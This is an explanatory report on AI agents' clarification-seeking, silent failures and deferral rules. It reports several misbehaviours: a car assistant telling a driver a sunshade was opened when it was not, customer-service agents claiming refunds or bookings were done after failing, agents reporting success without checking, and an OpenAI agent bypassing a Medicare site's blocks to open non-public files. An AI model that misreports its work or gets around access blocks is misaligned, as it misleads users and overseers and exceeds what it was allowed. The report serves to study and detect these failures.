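Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks, measured on 30 held-out tasks from each domain. The pass rate also rose, although the reward didn't include passing the task. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

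Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve. But every training task had gaps, so the model could have learned a simpler strategy of assuming that something is always missing and looking for it. Precision improved along with coverage, so the model didn't just ask more questions at random, though specific questions will fairly often identify a real gap when a task has many. Giving the trained model some tasks with no missing information and counting its questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

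### The same model in another harness

The HiL-Bench results come from SWE-agent, a research harness. For HiL-Dynamics, published in May 2026, Trinh and colleagues ran the tasks in products people use, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, the agents rarely asked for missing information. Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code passed 3%.

One reason was that some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code. Many of the information gaps in HiL-Bench appear only when the agent starts to work, so an agent in such a harness might recognise a gap but have no permitted way to ask about it.

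The researchers then added detailed instructions on when and how to ask, repeated them in the system prompt, and gave the agents a custom question tool alongside the built-in one. The agents used the custom tool far more effectively. The best versions raised the pass rate to 53% for Codex but only 15% for Claude Code.

The two products responded to different wording. Codex went from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7 when instructed that it must ask and would otherwise fail. Similar instructions added only 0.9 questions per run in Claude Code, whose pass rate reached 12%. The original instructions let the agent skip a question if it believed that the existing code contained the answer. Claude Code responded more to a ban on such inferences, which raised its pass rate by 22% but did not help Codex. The 22% must be a relative increase, because Claude Code's pass rate never exceeded 15%.

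The pass rates for the same two models vary widely with their surroundings:

| Model | Harness | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, default settings | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-agent | 32% in coding, 27% in database work |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, best instructions | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code, default settings | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-agent | 15% in coding, 39% in database work |
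| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code, best instructions | 15% |

The comparison between harnesses is rough because the two studies may have used different selections of tasks, but the 7% and 53% figures come from the same product and model. Whether an agent asks therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The model has to detect that information is missing, while the harness determines whether the agent can ask at that moment and how serious the gap must be before it should.

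A coverage figure for a model is therefore of little use to someone buying a product built on it, and a new system prompt can quickly change the figure. Users of a coding agent can change when it asks for help by editing a text file, whereas the owner of a car with an approved lane-keeping system can't change the conditions for a takeover request. The instructions that worked so well in Codex would probably also make it ask questions about fully specified tasks. HiL-Dynamics can't measure that drawback because all its tasks have missing information.

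### Missing tools and ambiguous requests in a car

Another benchmark, *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), does penalise needless questions. It tests language models as voice assistants in a simulated car, with 58 tools for functions such as navigation, charging and windows. A second model simulates the driver. Two of the three task types concern the limits of what the assistant knows or can do.

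In the first, the researchers remove something the task requires, such as a tool, one of its settings or the data it returns. The assistant should then admit that it can't help. In one example, the driver wanted the sunroof half open, and the car's rules required the sunshade to be open first. The assistant found the shade closed and had no tool to open it. It opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver that the shade was now fully open.

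In the second type, the request is ambiguous. The assistant must first look for the answer in the driver's stored preferences and the car's data, and ask only if several options remain. It fails if it acts too early or asks about something it could have looked up. In one case, a driver asked for the sunroof to be opened without saying how far. The stored preference was 50%, but the assistant never checked it and opened the roof completely. Correcting such a mistake afterwards doesn't improve the score, because unexpected movements could distract a driver.

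Kirmayr and colleagues ran every task three times. The current version has 98 tasks with something missing and 56 ambiguous ones. The three models with the best overall scores did as follows:

| Model | Missing: average run | Missing: all three runs | Ambiguous: average run | Ambiguous: all three runs | Ambiguous: at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 48% | 58% | 46% | 68% |
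| GPT-5 | 74% | 60% | 46% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 57% | 56% | 42% | 70% |

GPT-5 handled 36% of the ambiguous requests correctly every time and 32% never. With the remaining 32%, it sometimes resolved the ambiguity and sometimes didn't, even though it had the same tools each time. A developer who sees an assistant ask the right question in a demonstration therefore can't expect it to ask again. A manufacturer can test a seat belt switch once and expect it to work tomorrow, because the switch gives the same reading every time someone unbuckles.

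According to the project's website, the best model "hallucinates 40% of the time" when something is missing. That figure is the share of tasks in which GPT-5 failed at least one of three runs. In an average run, it failed 26% of the tasks, which is still high for an assistant that operates parts of a car.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on ambiguous requests but worse than the GPT models at reporting that something was missing, so an agent that handles one problem well may not handle the other well. The two problems also call for different remedies. A missing tool is easy to detect outside the model, because software can compare the tools that a rule requires with the tools that exist. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an entry to a CAR-bench competition in which ordinary code makes the decisive checks and approves or rejects the language model's proposals.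 Ambiguity is harder to check this way, because there is no list of everything a driver might mean by "some fresh air".

### Knowing that something is missing, and knowing what

An agent may ask one good question and then stop too soon. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using problems for which they could usually compute exactly which facts were missing. Suppose an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Identifying it can take up to three more facts: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. The first fact may be enough, but an agent that names an animal while two are still possible is guessing.

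The benchmark contains 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Its main measure is whether the model collected enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave, because a model can guess correctly without asking for the facts it lacks. On an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters chose the right answer in about 60–70% of cases without asking anything.

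In the logic problems, the researchers first asked the models how many facts were missing. The models answered "none" in only 0.6% of the problems, so they nearly always recognised that they needed more information. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

The models were worse at naming the missing facts. When two were missing, no model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of the problems, and with three missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling the models how many to look for helped only a little. They solved the problems when given the missing facts, so they were capable of the reasoning.

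The question "how many facts are missing?" probably explains much of why these models almost always noticed a gap while the agents in HiL-Bench missed so many. It prompts a model to look for missing facts. A coding agent gets a general instruction at the start and then has to notice a gap while working on something else. The logic problems are also short and list every fact that the model could ask for.

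Models whose written reasoning mentioned the relevant missing facts in the first step were more likely to collect enough of them in the end. A general remark that information was missing made almost no difference. An agent instructed to "consider whether anything is unclear" might therefore remark that information is missing without asking a useful question.

Models that kept asking questions for longer were more successful, and this link was stronger when more facts were missing, although only a few models were compared. A poor first question did little harm if the second was relevant. In that case, 12 of 14 models collected enough facts almost as often as after a good start, with a difference of at most five percentage points.

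In medical problems, models also gave fewer correct answers when they asked questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually obtained every necessary fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is recent or long-standing determines which examination should come next. Huang and colleagues treated every question as equally burdensome, which is unrealistic in medicine, where one question takes a few seconds and another requires a scan.

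### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Anthropic analysed about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. If Anthropic also counted questions per turn, Claude Code asked in somewhat more than 5% of turns.

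This agent is more active than the one that passed 3% of the tasks in HiL-Dynamics, but both findings can be right. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, which means many users are at the keyboard and can answer. Harder tasks also contain more to ask about, so an agent could ask twice as many questions and still cover the same share of the missing information, or a smaller one.

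The reasons for stopping also differ from those in the benchmarks. Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the sessions, sorted the most common ones as follows:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
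| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third row clearly matches the gaps in HiL-Bench, although a choice between approaches can also reveal that a request is ambiguous. Requests for credentials are closer to a measured limit, because a login page blocks the agent however confident the agent is.

Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, that some of its questions may be unnecessary, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the results. In Anthropic's data, when users interrupted Claude, 32% did so to provide missing technical context or corrections. Claude perhaps should have asked for some of that context, but the category also includes ordinary mistakes, and it excludes wrong guesses that users didn't notice.

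## How often do AI agents fail while reporting success?

An agent that guesses wrongly usually still writes a closing message, which is often all the user reads. In tests of customer-service agents on airline and retail requests, nearly half of the failed runs ended with the agent telling the customer that it had completed the request.

### Four ways to end a failed task

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund, and the agent doesn't issue it. The run can end in four ways:

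| Outcome | What the customer sees | What the customer probably does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | A question about which card to refund | Answers it |
| The agent admits failure | A message that it can't process the refund | Calls the shop |
| The agent stops without comment | Nothing | Waits, then tries again |
| The agent claims success | A message that the refund is on its way | Closes the chat |

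The third and fourth outcomes are both silent failures, and the fourth is also a false success. A false success is worse than a missing alert because it removes the customer's reason to look. Suppose 90% of customers check their bank account if the chat stops, but only 20% check after reading that the refund is on its way (both figures are invented). Out of 100 failed refunds, customers would miss 10 in the first case and 80 in the second.

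An agent can falsely report success without intending to deceive. It may have called the wrong tool or misread the tool's output, then repeated the mistake in its closing message.

### Nearly 10,000 customer-service runs

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. At the end of each run, software compares the state of the environment, such as an airline's bookings, with the state that the task required. The agents used eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all have successors by now. They failed 1,730 of the runs:

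| | Runs | Failures | Claimed success | Asked, handed over or admitted failure | Unclear | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6% |

The three middle percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. The agents completed most tasks, so they misled about one in ten airline and retail customers. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the success claims in airline and retail were false.

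Comparing models requires knowing both how often each one fails and what share of its failures it reports as successes. That share was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. A model with a higher share can still mislead fewer customers if it fails less often. For example, a model that fails 5% of its tasks and reports 80% of those failures as successes misleads 4% of its customers, while one that fails 30% and reports only 20% of those failures as successes misleads 6%.

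### How the labels were made

Advani sorted the failures using software that searched each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contained claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and the second contained phrases such as "I cannot", "unable to process", "shall I proceed" and offers to transfer the customer to a human. The software labelled a message a false success if it contained phrases from only the first set, an "honest failure" if it contained phrases from only the second, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

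The honest failures therefore group together agents that asked for confirmation, transferred the customer or admitted failure. This grouping is enough to count false successes, but not to measure how often the agents escalated.

A human annotator then read 200 of the labelled runs in full and judged each one before seeing the software's label. The annotator's judgments matched the labels on 91.5% of the runs, including 92 of the 100 that the software had labelled as false successes. The check left out the 361 ambiguous runs. If all of those were false successes, the share of failures that were false successes would rise from 36% to 56%.

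Some of the messages may also be partly true. A run fails if any part of the final state is wrong, so an agent could correctly report cancelling a booking but fail because it refunded the wrong amount.

### Why telecom agents rarely claimed false success

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, and the customer cannot check what the agent reports. The telecom tasks include fixing problems with a device, whose state the simulated customer can check. If the agent tells a customer that their phone is back online, the customer can look at the phone and reply that it isn't. The agent then has to keep working, hand over the case or give up.

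This would explain why only 3% of telecom failures were false successes, but Advani presents it as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only part of the benchmark where the customer has this ability, it had just 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two parts in many other ways. For example, its agents may have clearer instructions about when to transfer a customer.

The wording of the messages can't explain the whole difference. An agent that wrongly reports a working connection might not use any phrase on the list, so its message would count as ambiguous. But even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the telecom figure would be 21%, less than half the figure for airline or retail.

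### Older agents with a status field

Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, a benchmark of personal tasks such as payments, shopping and email. The runs used much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). An AppWorld agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes, so labeling the runs didn't require searching for phrases.

Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, and Advani excluded them. Agents with the other two designs claimed success in 1,425 failed runs and reported failure in 454, so they reported 76% of these failures as successes. They claimed success 2,014 times in total, and 71% of those claims were false.

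The 76% excludes 1,042 runs that had the same two designs but ended without any status. If those runs count as failures, the agent reported success in about half of all failures, gave no status in just over a third, and reported failure in the rest.

Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures on easy tasks, but in 70% on the hardest ones. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. The agents that claimed success may therefore have stopped before seeing any sign of trouble.

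### Why language-model judges miss false success

A company could have a second language model read each run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tried this with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 of the customer-service runs. He varied the instructions, for example asking the judges to work through a checklist, go through the run step by step, or judge it without the agent's own messages.

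None of the 28 combinations of judge model and instructions separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, and only three reached 0.60. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, but the best of them still reached only 0.63.

Advani attributes this to the agents' confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs with admissions of failure. They therefore tended to catch failures that the agent had already admitted, which can be found without a judge. But the closing message can't be the only cause, because removing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64.

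On AppWorld, the judges scored at most 0.54, but this result means little because the comparison is between false successes and admitted failures, and the agent failed in both. A judge that correctly marked every run as failed, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

None of the five judges is a 2026 model, and newer ones may read a run more carefully.

### Detectors that count words

Advani got better results with much simpler software, by training detectors on runs with known outcomes. The detectors count the words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and combine the weighted counts into a probability that the agent falsely reported success. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

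Part of the detector's performance could come from how the labels were defined. The definition requires a phrase such as "has been" in false successes but not in real ones, and "has been" was also the detector's strongest clue. To test this, Advani removed the 30 strongest clues, and the result barely changed. But the same tasks appeared in that test's training and test data, so the detector could have compensated by recognising tasks that agents often fail.

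The paper also estimates that a team able to check only 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with the detector and 13% with the best judge. These figures aren't comparable. The detector's figure fits a collection in which 7% of runs are false successes, as in the full data with other failures excluded. The judge's figure fits the small test set, where nearly half of the runs were false successes. At that rate, checking 10% of runs can't find more than about 21% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge.

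The 72% also seems to come from familiar tasks, on which the detector had an AUROC of 0.94. The bell-curve model from the discussion of confidence scores allows a fairer comparison. Out of 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, a team that checks the 100 most suspicious would find roughly this many:

| Method | AUROC | False successes found | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.50 | 7 | 63 |
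| Best judge | 0.64 | 14 | 56 |
| Detector, new tasks | 0.83 | 32 | 38 |
| Detector, familiar tasks | 0.94 | 50 | 20 |

On new tasks, the detector would find about twice as many of these failures as the judge, whereas the paper states four to eight times as many. It would still miss more than half, and two thirds of the runs it flagged would be fine. But it is about 3,300 times faster than a judge, so a company can use it to check every run.

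The detector also has to be trained on the vocabulary of each business. A detector trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of at most 0.70. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 labelled honest failures from the new business raised this to 0.83. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the database.

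### Eight weeks with one assistant

In a benchmark, software can check every claim an agent makes against a known correct final state. Everyday use often has no such record, so somebody has to notice that the output is wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes this situation in a personal assistant that connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest.

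Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. The failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days.

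In four incidents, the system turned an error into plausible text, which Wu calls "fail-plausible". In one, a damaged character in scraped text made a request to a model fail. A bug saved the error messages in the file meant for the job's findings. The model that wrote the final summary received these messages instead of news and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". No such crisis had occurred at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The user received the analysis as a routine digest.

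The digest did not state that the job had succeeded, but it looked normal, which had the same effect. The user would have checked the log files after seeing an error message, but a fluent article gave them no reason to.

Ordinary code can also falsely report success. In one case, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a backup routine sent the user leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had run. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks.

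In another incident, an agent wrote notes into a file that controlled how the system replied to messages, inadvertently causing every reply to reach the user empty. The failure lasted 13 hours, at the short end of the range, perhaps because users easily notice when an assistant doesn't answer.

The evidence is Wu's own account of a single system, which Wu built and operates. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped write the software and the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. The 70% figure is rough, and Wu's selection of incidents favours human discovery because faults that the tests caught in time never became silent failures. Wu also sets aside half an hour a week to read the output critically, which few users would do. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are not included.

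The study also doesn't count the assistant's correct outputs, so it can't provide a failure rate. It does show that wrong output can continue for weeks while thousands of tests pass.

### Patches that pass their tests

A coding agent can truthfully report that all tests pass and still leave the user with a broken result. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in security patches. They ran seven agent frameworks on 150 tasks in writing secure code or repairing known weaknesses, which produced 1,030 usable runs.

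Software first selected the patches that passed the available functional checks but looked insecure. Of these 252 candidates, the researchers confirmed 170 as silent failures after reading the code. In 48% of these failures, the agent left out a necessary protection, in 31% the repair introduced a new weakness, and in 21% the agent added a protection that an attacker could get around. One patch, for example, added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command it was supposed to remove. It passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

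The 170 cases are 17% of the runs, but this doesn't estimate how often agents fail this way, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find further kinds of failure and every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The software may also have missed insecure patches, which nobody then reviewed. The misleading signal here is the passing test, since the study didn't examine the agents' closing messages.

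Four of the frameworks divide the work between several agents. Most of their failed runs included an agent that reviewed the result, but it rarely flagged the weakness. In one case, the planning agent left out a restriction on which files a user could open, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the features worked.

Changing the framework often didn't help. On 26 of the tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. The shared model is an obvious possible cause, but the frameworks also received nearly the same instructions, and the study can't separate their effects.

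### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medical care. Albanese told reporters that the site had blocked the agent, but that the agent "found a way around those blocks". OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

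A refusal from a website is a clear sign that the agent should stop or ask. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June and reports that OpenAI, the agent's developer, didn't learn of it until August. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

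The incident therefore went undetected for up to eight weeks inside the company that ran the agent. The Australian government went longer without being told, because OpenAI didn't email it until 10 September. The company's public statements describe what the agent accessed but not what it reported when it finished, so this was a silent failure but not necessarily one the agent reported as a success.

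The Australian agency that runs the portal hadn't detected the access either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

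## When should an agent ask, and can asking in time be guaranteed?

An agent that asks about everything wastes people's time, but if it never asks, people discover its failures late or not at all. When it should ask depends on how much a question would burden people, how much harm a failure would do and how likely the agent is to succeed alone. Some researchers have proved that certain agents ask in time, but their proofs rely on assumptions that language-model agents mostly don't meet.

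### The basic rule

C. K. Chow studied this trade-off in 1970 for systems that classify patterns and can reject an uncertain case instead of guessing. His reasoning carries over to agents. Suppose that asking costs c and always leads to success, that an unaided failure costs L, and that the agent succeeds alone with probability p. Proceeding then costs (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should ask when

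c < (1 − p)L, which means p < 1 − c/L.

If a question takes 15 minutes of someone's time and a failure takes an hour to repair, L is 4c and the threshold is 0.75. An agent that estimates a 0.77 chance of success on every task would proceed, because by that estimate its expected loss is 0.23 × 4c = 0.92c, slightly less than the c lost by asking. If it succeeds at only 22% of tasks, its actual expected loss is 0.78 × 4c ≈ 3.1c. The 0.77 and 22% are Gemini 3 Pro's averages after coding work in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

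Over 100 tasks, this agent causes 78 hours of repairs, whereas asking every time would take 25 hours. An agent that knew exactly which tasks it would fail would need only 19.5 hours of help. Correcting the overconfidence therefore saves 53 hours, and perfect discrimination saves 5.5 more. But for an agent that succeeds at 75% of its tasks, always asking and never asking both take 25 hours per 100 tasks, while asking about only the 25 failures would take about six. Discrimination is most valuable when the agent's average success rate is close to the threshold.

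Real helpers also make mistakes. If the task succeeds with probability q after the agent asks, the rule becomes

p < q − c/L.

The agent should ask when help would raise the chance of success by more than c/L, here 25 percentage points. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. If people are so tired of questions that they approve whatever they see, q may be barely higher than p, and under this rule the agent should proceed even when it is likely to fail.

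### Irreversible harm, slow replies and shared supervisors

Irreversible harm raises L. If deleting a customer's only backup is 1,000 times as harmful as asking a question, the agent should ask unless its chance of being right exceeds 99.9%. A test of 100 tasks is too small to confirm such a figure. Supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

Repetition makes this worse, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster, has only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of avoiding it throughout. The agent also has to ask before the harmful action, but in the web-search tests by Li and colleagues, confidence separated failures from successes well only at the end of a run.

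Slow replies raise c. Suppose a failure takes four hours to repair, an answer takes 10 minutes of someone's time, and each hour of waiting is as bad as another 10 minutes of work. If the user answers immediately, the threshold is 1 − 10/240 ≈ 96%. If the user has gone home and will reply in 12 hours, c is 130 minutes and the threshold falls to 46%. An agent with a 70% chance of success should therefore ask if the user can answer immediately, but proceed if the user has gone home. It should still wait until morning before deleting the backup, because a large enough L outweighs any delay. The agent can also lose less time to waiting by asking before the user leaves, or by working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

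When many agents share one supervisor, each question also delays the others. Suppose a person needs three minutes per answer on average and each agent asks two questions an hour. If questions arrive at random and the answering times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time to an answer with N agents:

average time = 1 / (20 − 2N) hours.

With five agents, the average wait is six minutes, and with nine it is 30 minutes. With ten, the queue grows without limit, much as the robotaxi requests did during the San Francisco power cut. An agent that counts only its own waiting time will ask too often, because its requests also delay the others.

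A supervisor who can't answer every question should start with those where an answer would prevent the largest expected loss, (1 − p)L, where p is the agent's chance of succeeding without help and L is the loss from a mistake. If an agent has a 60% chance of formatting a report correctly and a mistake would lose 10 minutes, the expected loss is four minutes. If another agent has a 95% chance of changing a payment system safely and a mistake would lose 1,000 minutes, the expected loss is 50 minutes, so the supervisor should answer the second agent first even though it is more likely to succeed.

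### Handing over partway through the work

The basic rule uses a single estimate, but an agent's chance of success changes as it works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proposes that a small language model re-estimate its chance of success with every token it writes and hand the task to a stronger model when the estimate falls too low. The same reasoning applies when the helper is a person.

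After each token, software records a signal, such as how uncertain the model was about what to write next. From past runs with known outcomes, it has learned how often each signal occurs in successful and failed runs. It then updates the odds of success:

new odds = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successful runs / frequency in failed runs).

An agent that starts with a 60% chance of success has odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance. After three such signals, the chance is 16%. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent of each other among runs with the same outcome. Shaikh acknowledges that this is false for real text, where one uncertain token often follows another.

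Finishing the work also costs something. If each remaining step costs κ, a handover costs γ (including the delay) and the stronger model succeeds with probability q, then handing over at step t of T is cheaper than finishing alone when

p < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

If the helper is perfect, this reduces to the basic rule at the last step. Earlier in the run, the last term raises the threshold because handing over saves the remaining steps.

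This formula ignores a third option, writing a little more before deciding. In Shaikh's simulation, the formula sets the first threshold at 0.83. The simulated agent starts with a 60% chance of success, so it hands over 62% of the tasks after a single token. The best schedule, which Shaikh computes backwards from the last step, keeps the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end and then raises it to 0.75, because waiting carries almost no penalty and every token provides more evidence. This schedule hands over 40% of the tasks in total, compared with 68% under the formula, and raises accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%. If the penalty per token is ten times as large, however, the best schedule is to hand over immediately.

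Shaikh also proves a limit on the harm from bad estimates. At the threshold where both options cost the same,

extra cost ≤ L × average |estimated chance − true chance|.

For the agent that states 0.77 and succeeds 22% of the time, the limit is 4c × 0.55 = 2.2c, just above its actual extra loss of 3.12c − c = 2.12c. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the estimate before refining the decision rule. That is good advice for an agent this overconfident, but the proof defines "true chance" as the best estimate anyone could make from the same signals. If those signals contain no information, a calibrated but useless estimate therefore adds no loss by this measure.

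He tested a simpler version on 257 short Python tasks, with one fixed threshold and two Qwen models. Alone, the small model solved 62% of the tasks and the larger one 81%. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 75%. Handing over a random 37% would have solved about 69%, so the estimate added five or six percentage points. Both models failed 43 of the tasks, so no handover rule could have solved those.

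With early handovers, the pair generated about as many tokens as the small model alone, and 30% fewer than a system that handed over doubtful answers only after completing them. But this count weights all tokens equally, and the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters. If each of its tokens takes five times as much compute, the pair uses roughly twice as much compute as the small model alone, though still less than the system that waits.

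The estimate was no better than chance at the start (an AUROC of 0.51) and reached 0.76 at the end, so early handovers rely on weaker evidence. Mistaken handovers would waste more effort if the helper were human, because a person can't take over a third of an agent's tasks with effort equivalent to a few hundred tokens.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

These rules all require a trustworthy probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses past cases to set a threshold for which options to keep, and it guarantees how often the correct answer will be among them. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated.

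In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each of the five.

To set the threshold, the researchers collect 400 scenarios and label the correct action in each. For every scenario, they compute a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means that the model gave the correct action little chance. To include the correct action in at least 1 − ε of new cases, they sort the N scores from low to high and take the one at position

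(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.93. The robot then keeps every action the model rates at a probability of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, or 7%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 72% and the metal bowl 20%, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If there is only one bowl and the model gives 95% to putting it in the microwave, the robot keeps only that action and carries it out.

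In symbols, if C(x) is the set of actions that the robot keeps in situation x and y is the correct action, the guarantee is

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The guarantee assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution. If the human also always chooses correctly, the robot completes at least 1 − ε of its tasks. This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. To cover the set they actually collected, Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the robot keeps more actions and asks more often.

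Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment. If each of ten steps independently had 95% coverage, the robot would keep the correct action at every step only 60% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the step at which the model was least confident in the correct action. The resulting threshold covers the entire task, but setting it requires a calibration set of complete tasks with the correct action labelled at every step.

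The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when coverage is dangerously low in a minority of them. A robot with 94% coverage in the easiest 90% of cases and 4% in the hardest 10% still has 85% coverage overall. The failure rate when the robot acts without asking can also be much higher than ε. If it acts without asking in 30% of cases and all its failures occur there, a 15% overall failure rate means that half of those actions are wrong.

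### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Conformal prediction allows a fixed share of failures, which is too lenient if one failure could be catastrophic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent that avoids disasters nobody has described to it. The agent can let a mentor, such as a human, choose any action for it.

The agent considers many world models, each a complete hypothesis about how its actions affect what it observes and the rewards it receives. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates with experience. To choose an action, it takes models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, say 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

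To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour, favouring more probable ones. It then calculates how much reward the mentor would obtain in that world. The agent defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set of world models contains the true one, μ, that its set of hypotheses about the mentor also contains the truth, and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive amount. They then prove two results about performance, both of which hold with probability 1:

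- In the long run, the expected reward of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's.
- The probability that the agent defers approaches 0.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened before, such as the agent deleting a backup. It also assumes that the agent's world models are rich enough to include a check for whether E has happened. The theorem then states that

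P(the agent never causes E for the first time by itself) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model. The proof imagines a false world, identical to the real one until E happens, after which the reward is zero for ever. The constant c_E is the initial probability of this false world divided by w(μ).

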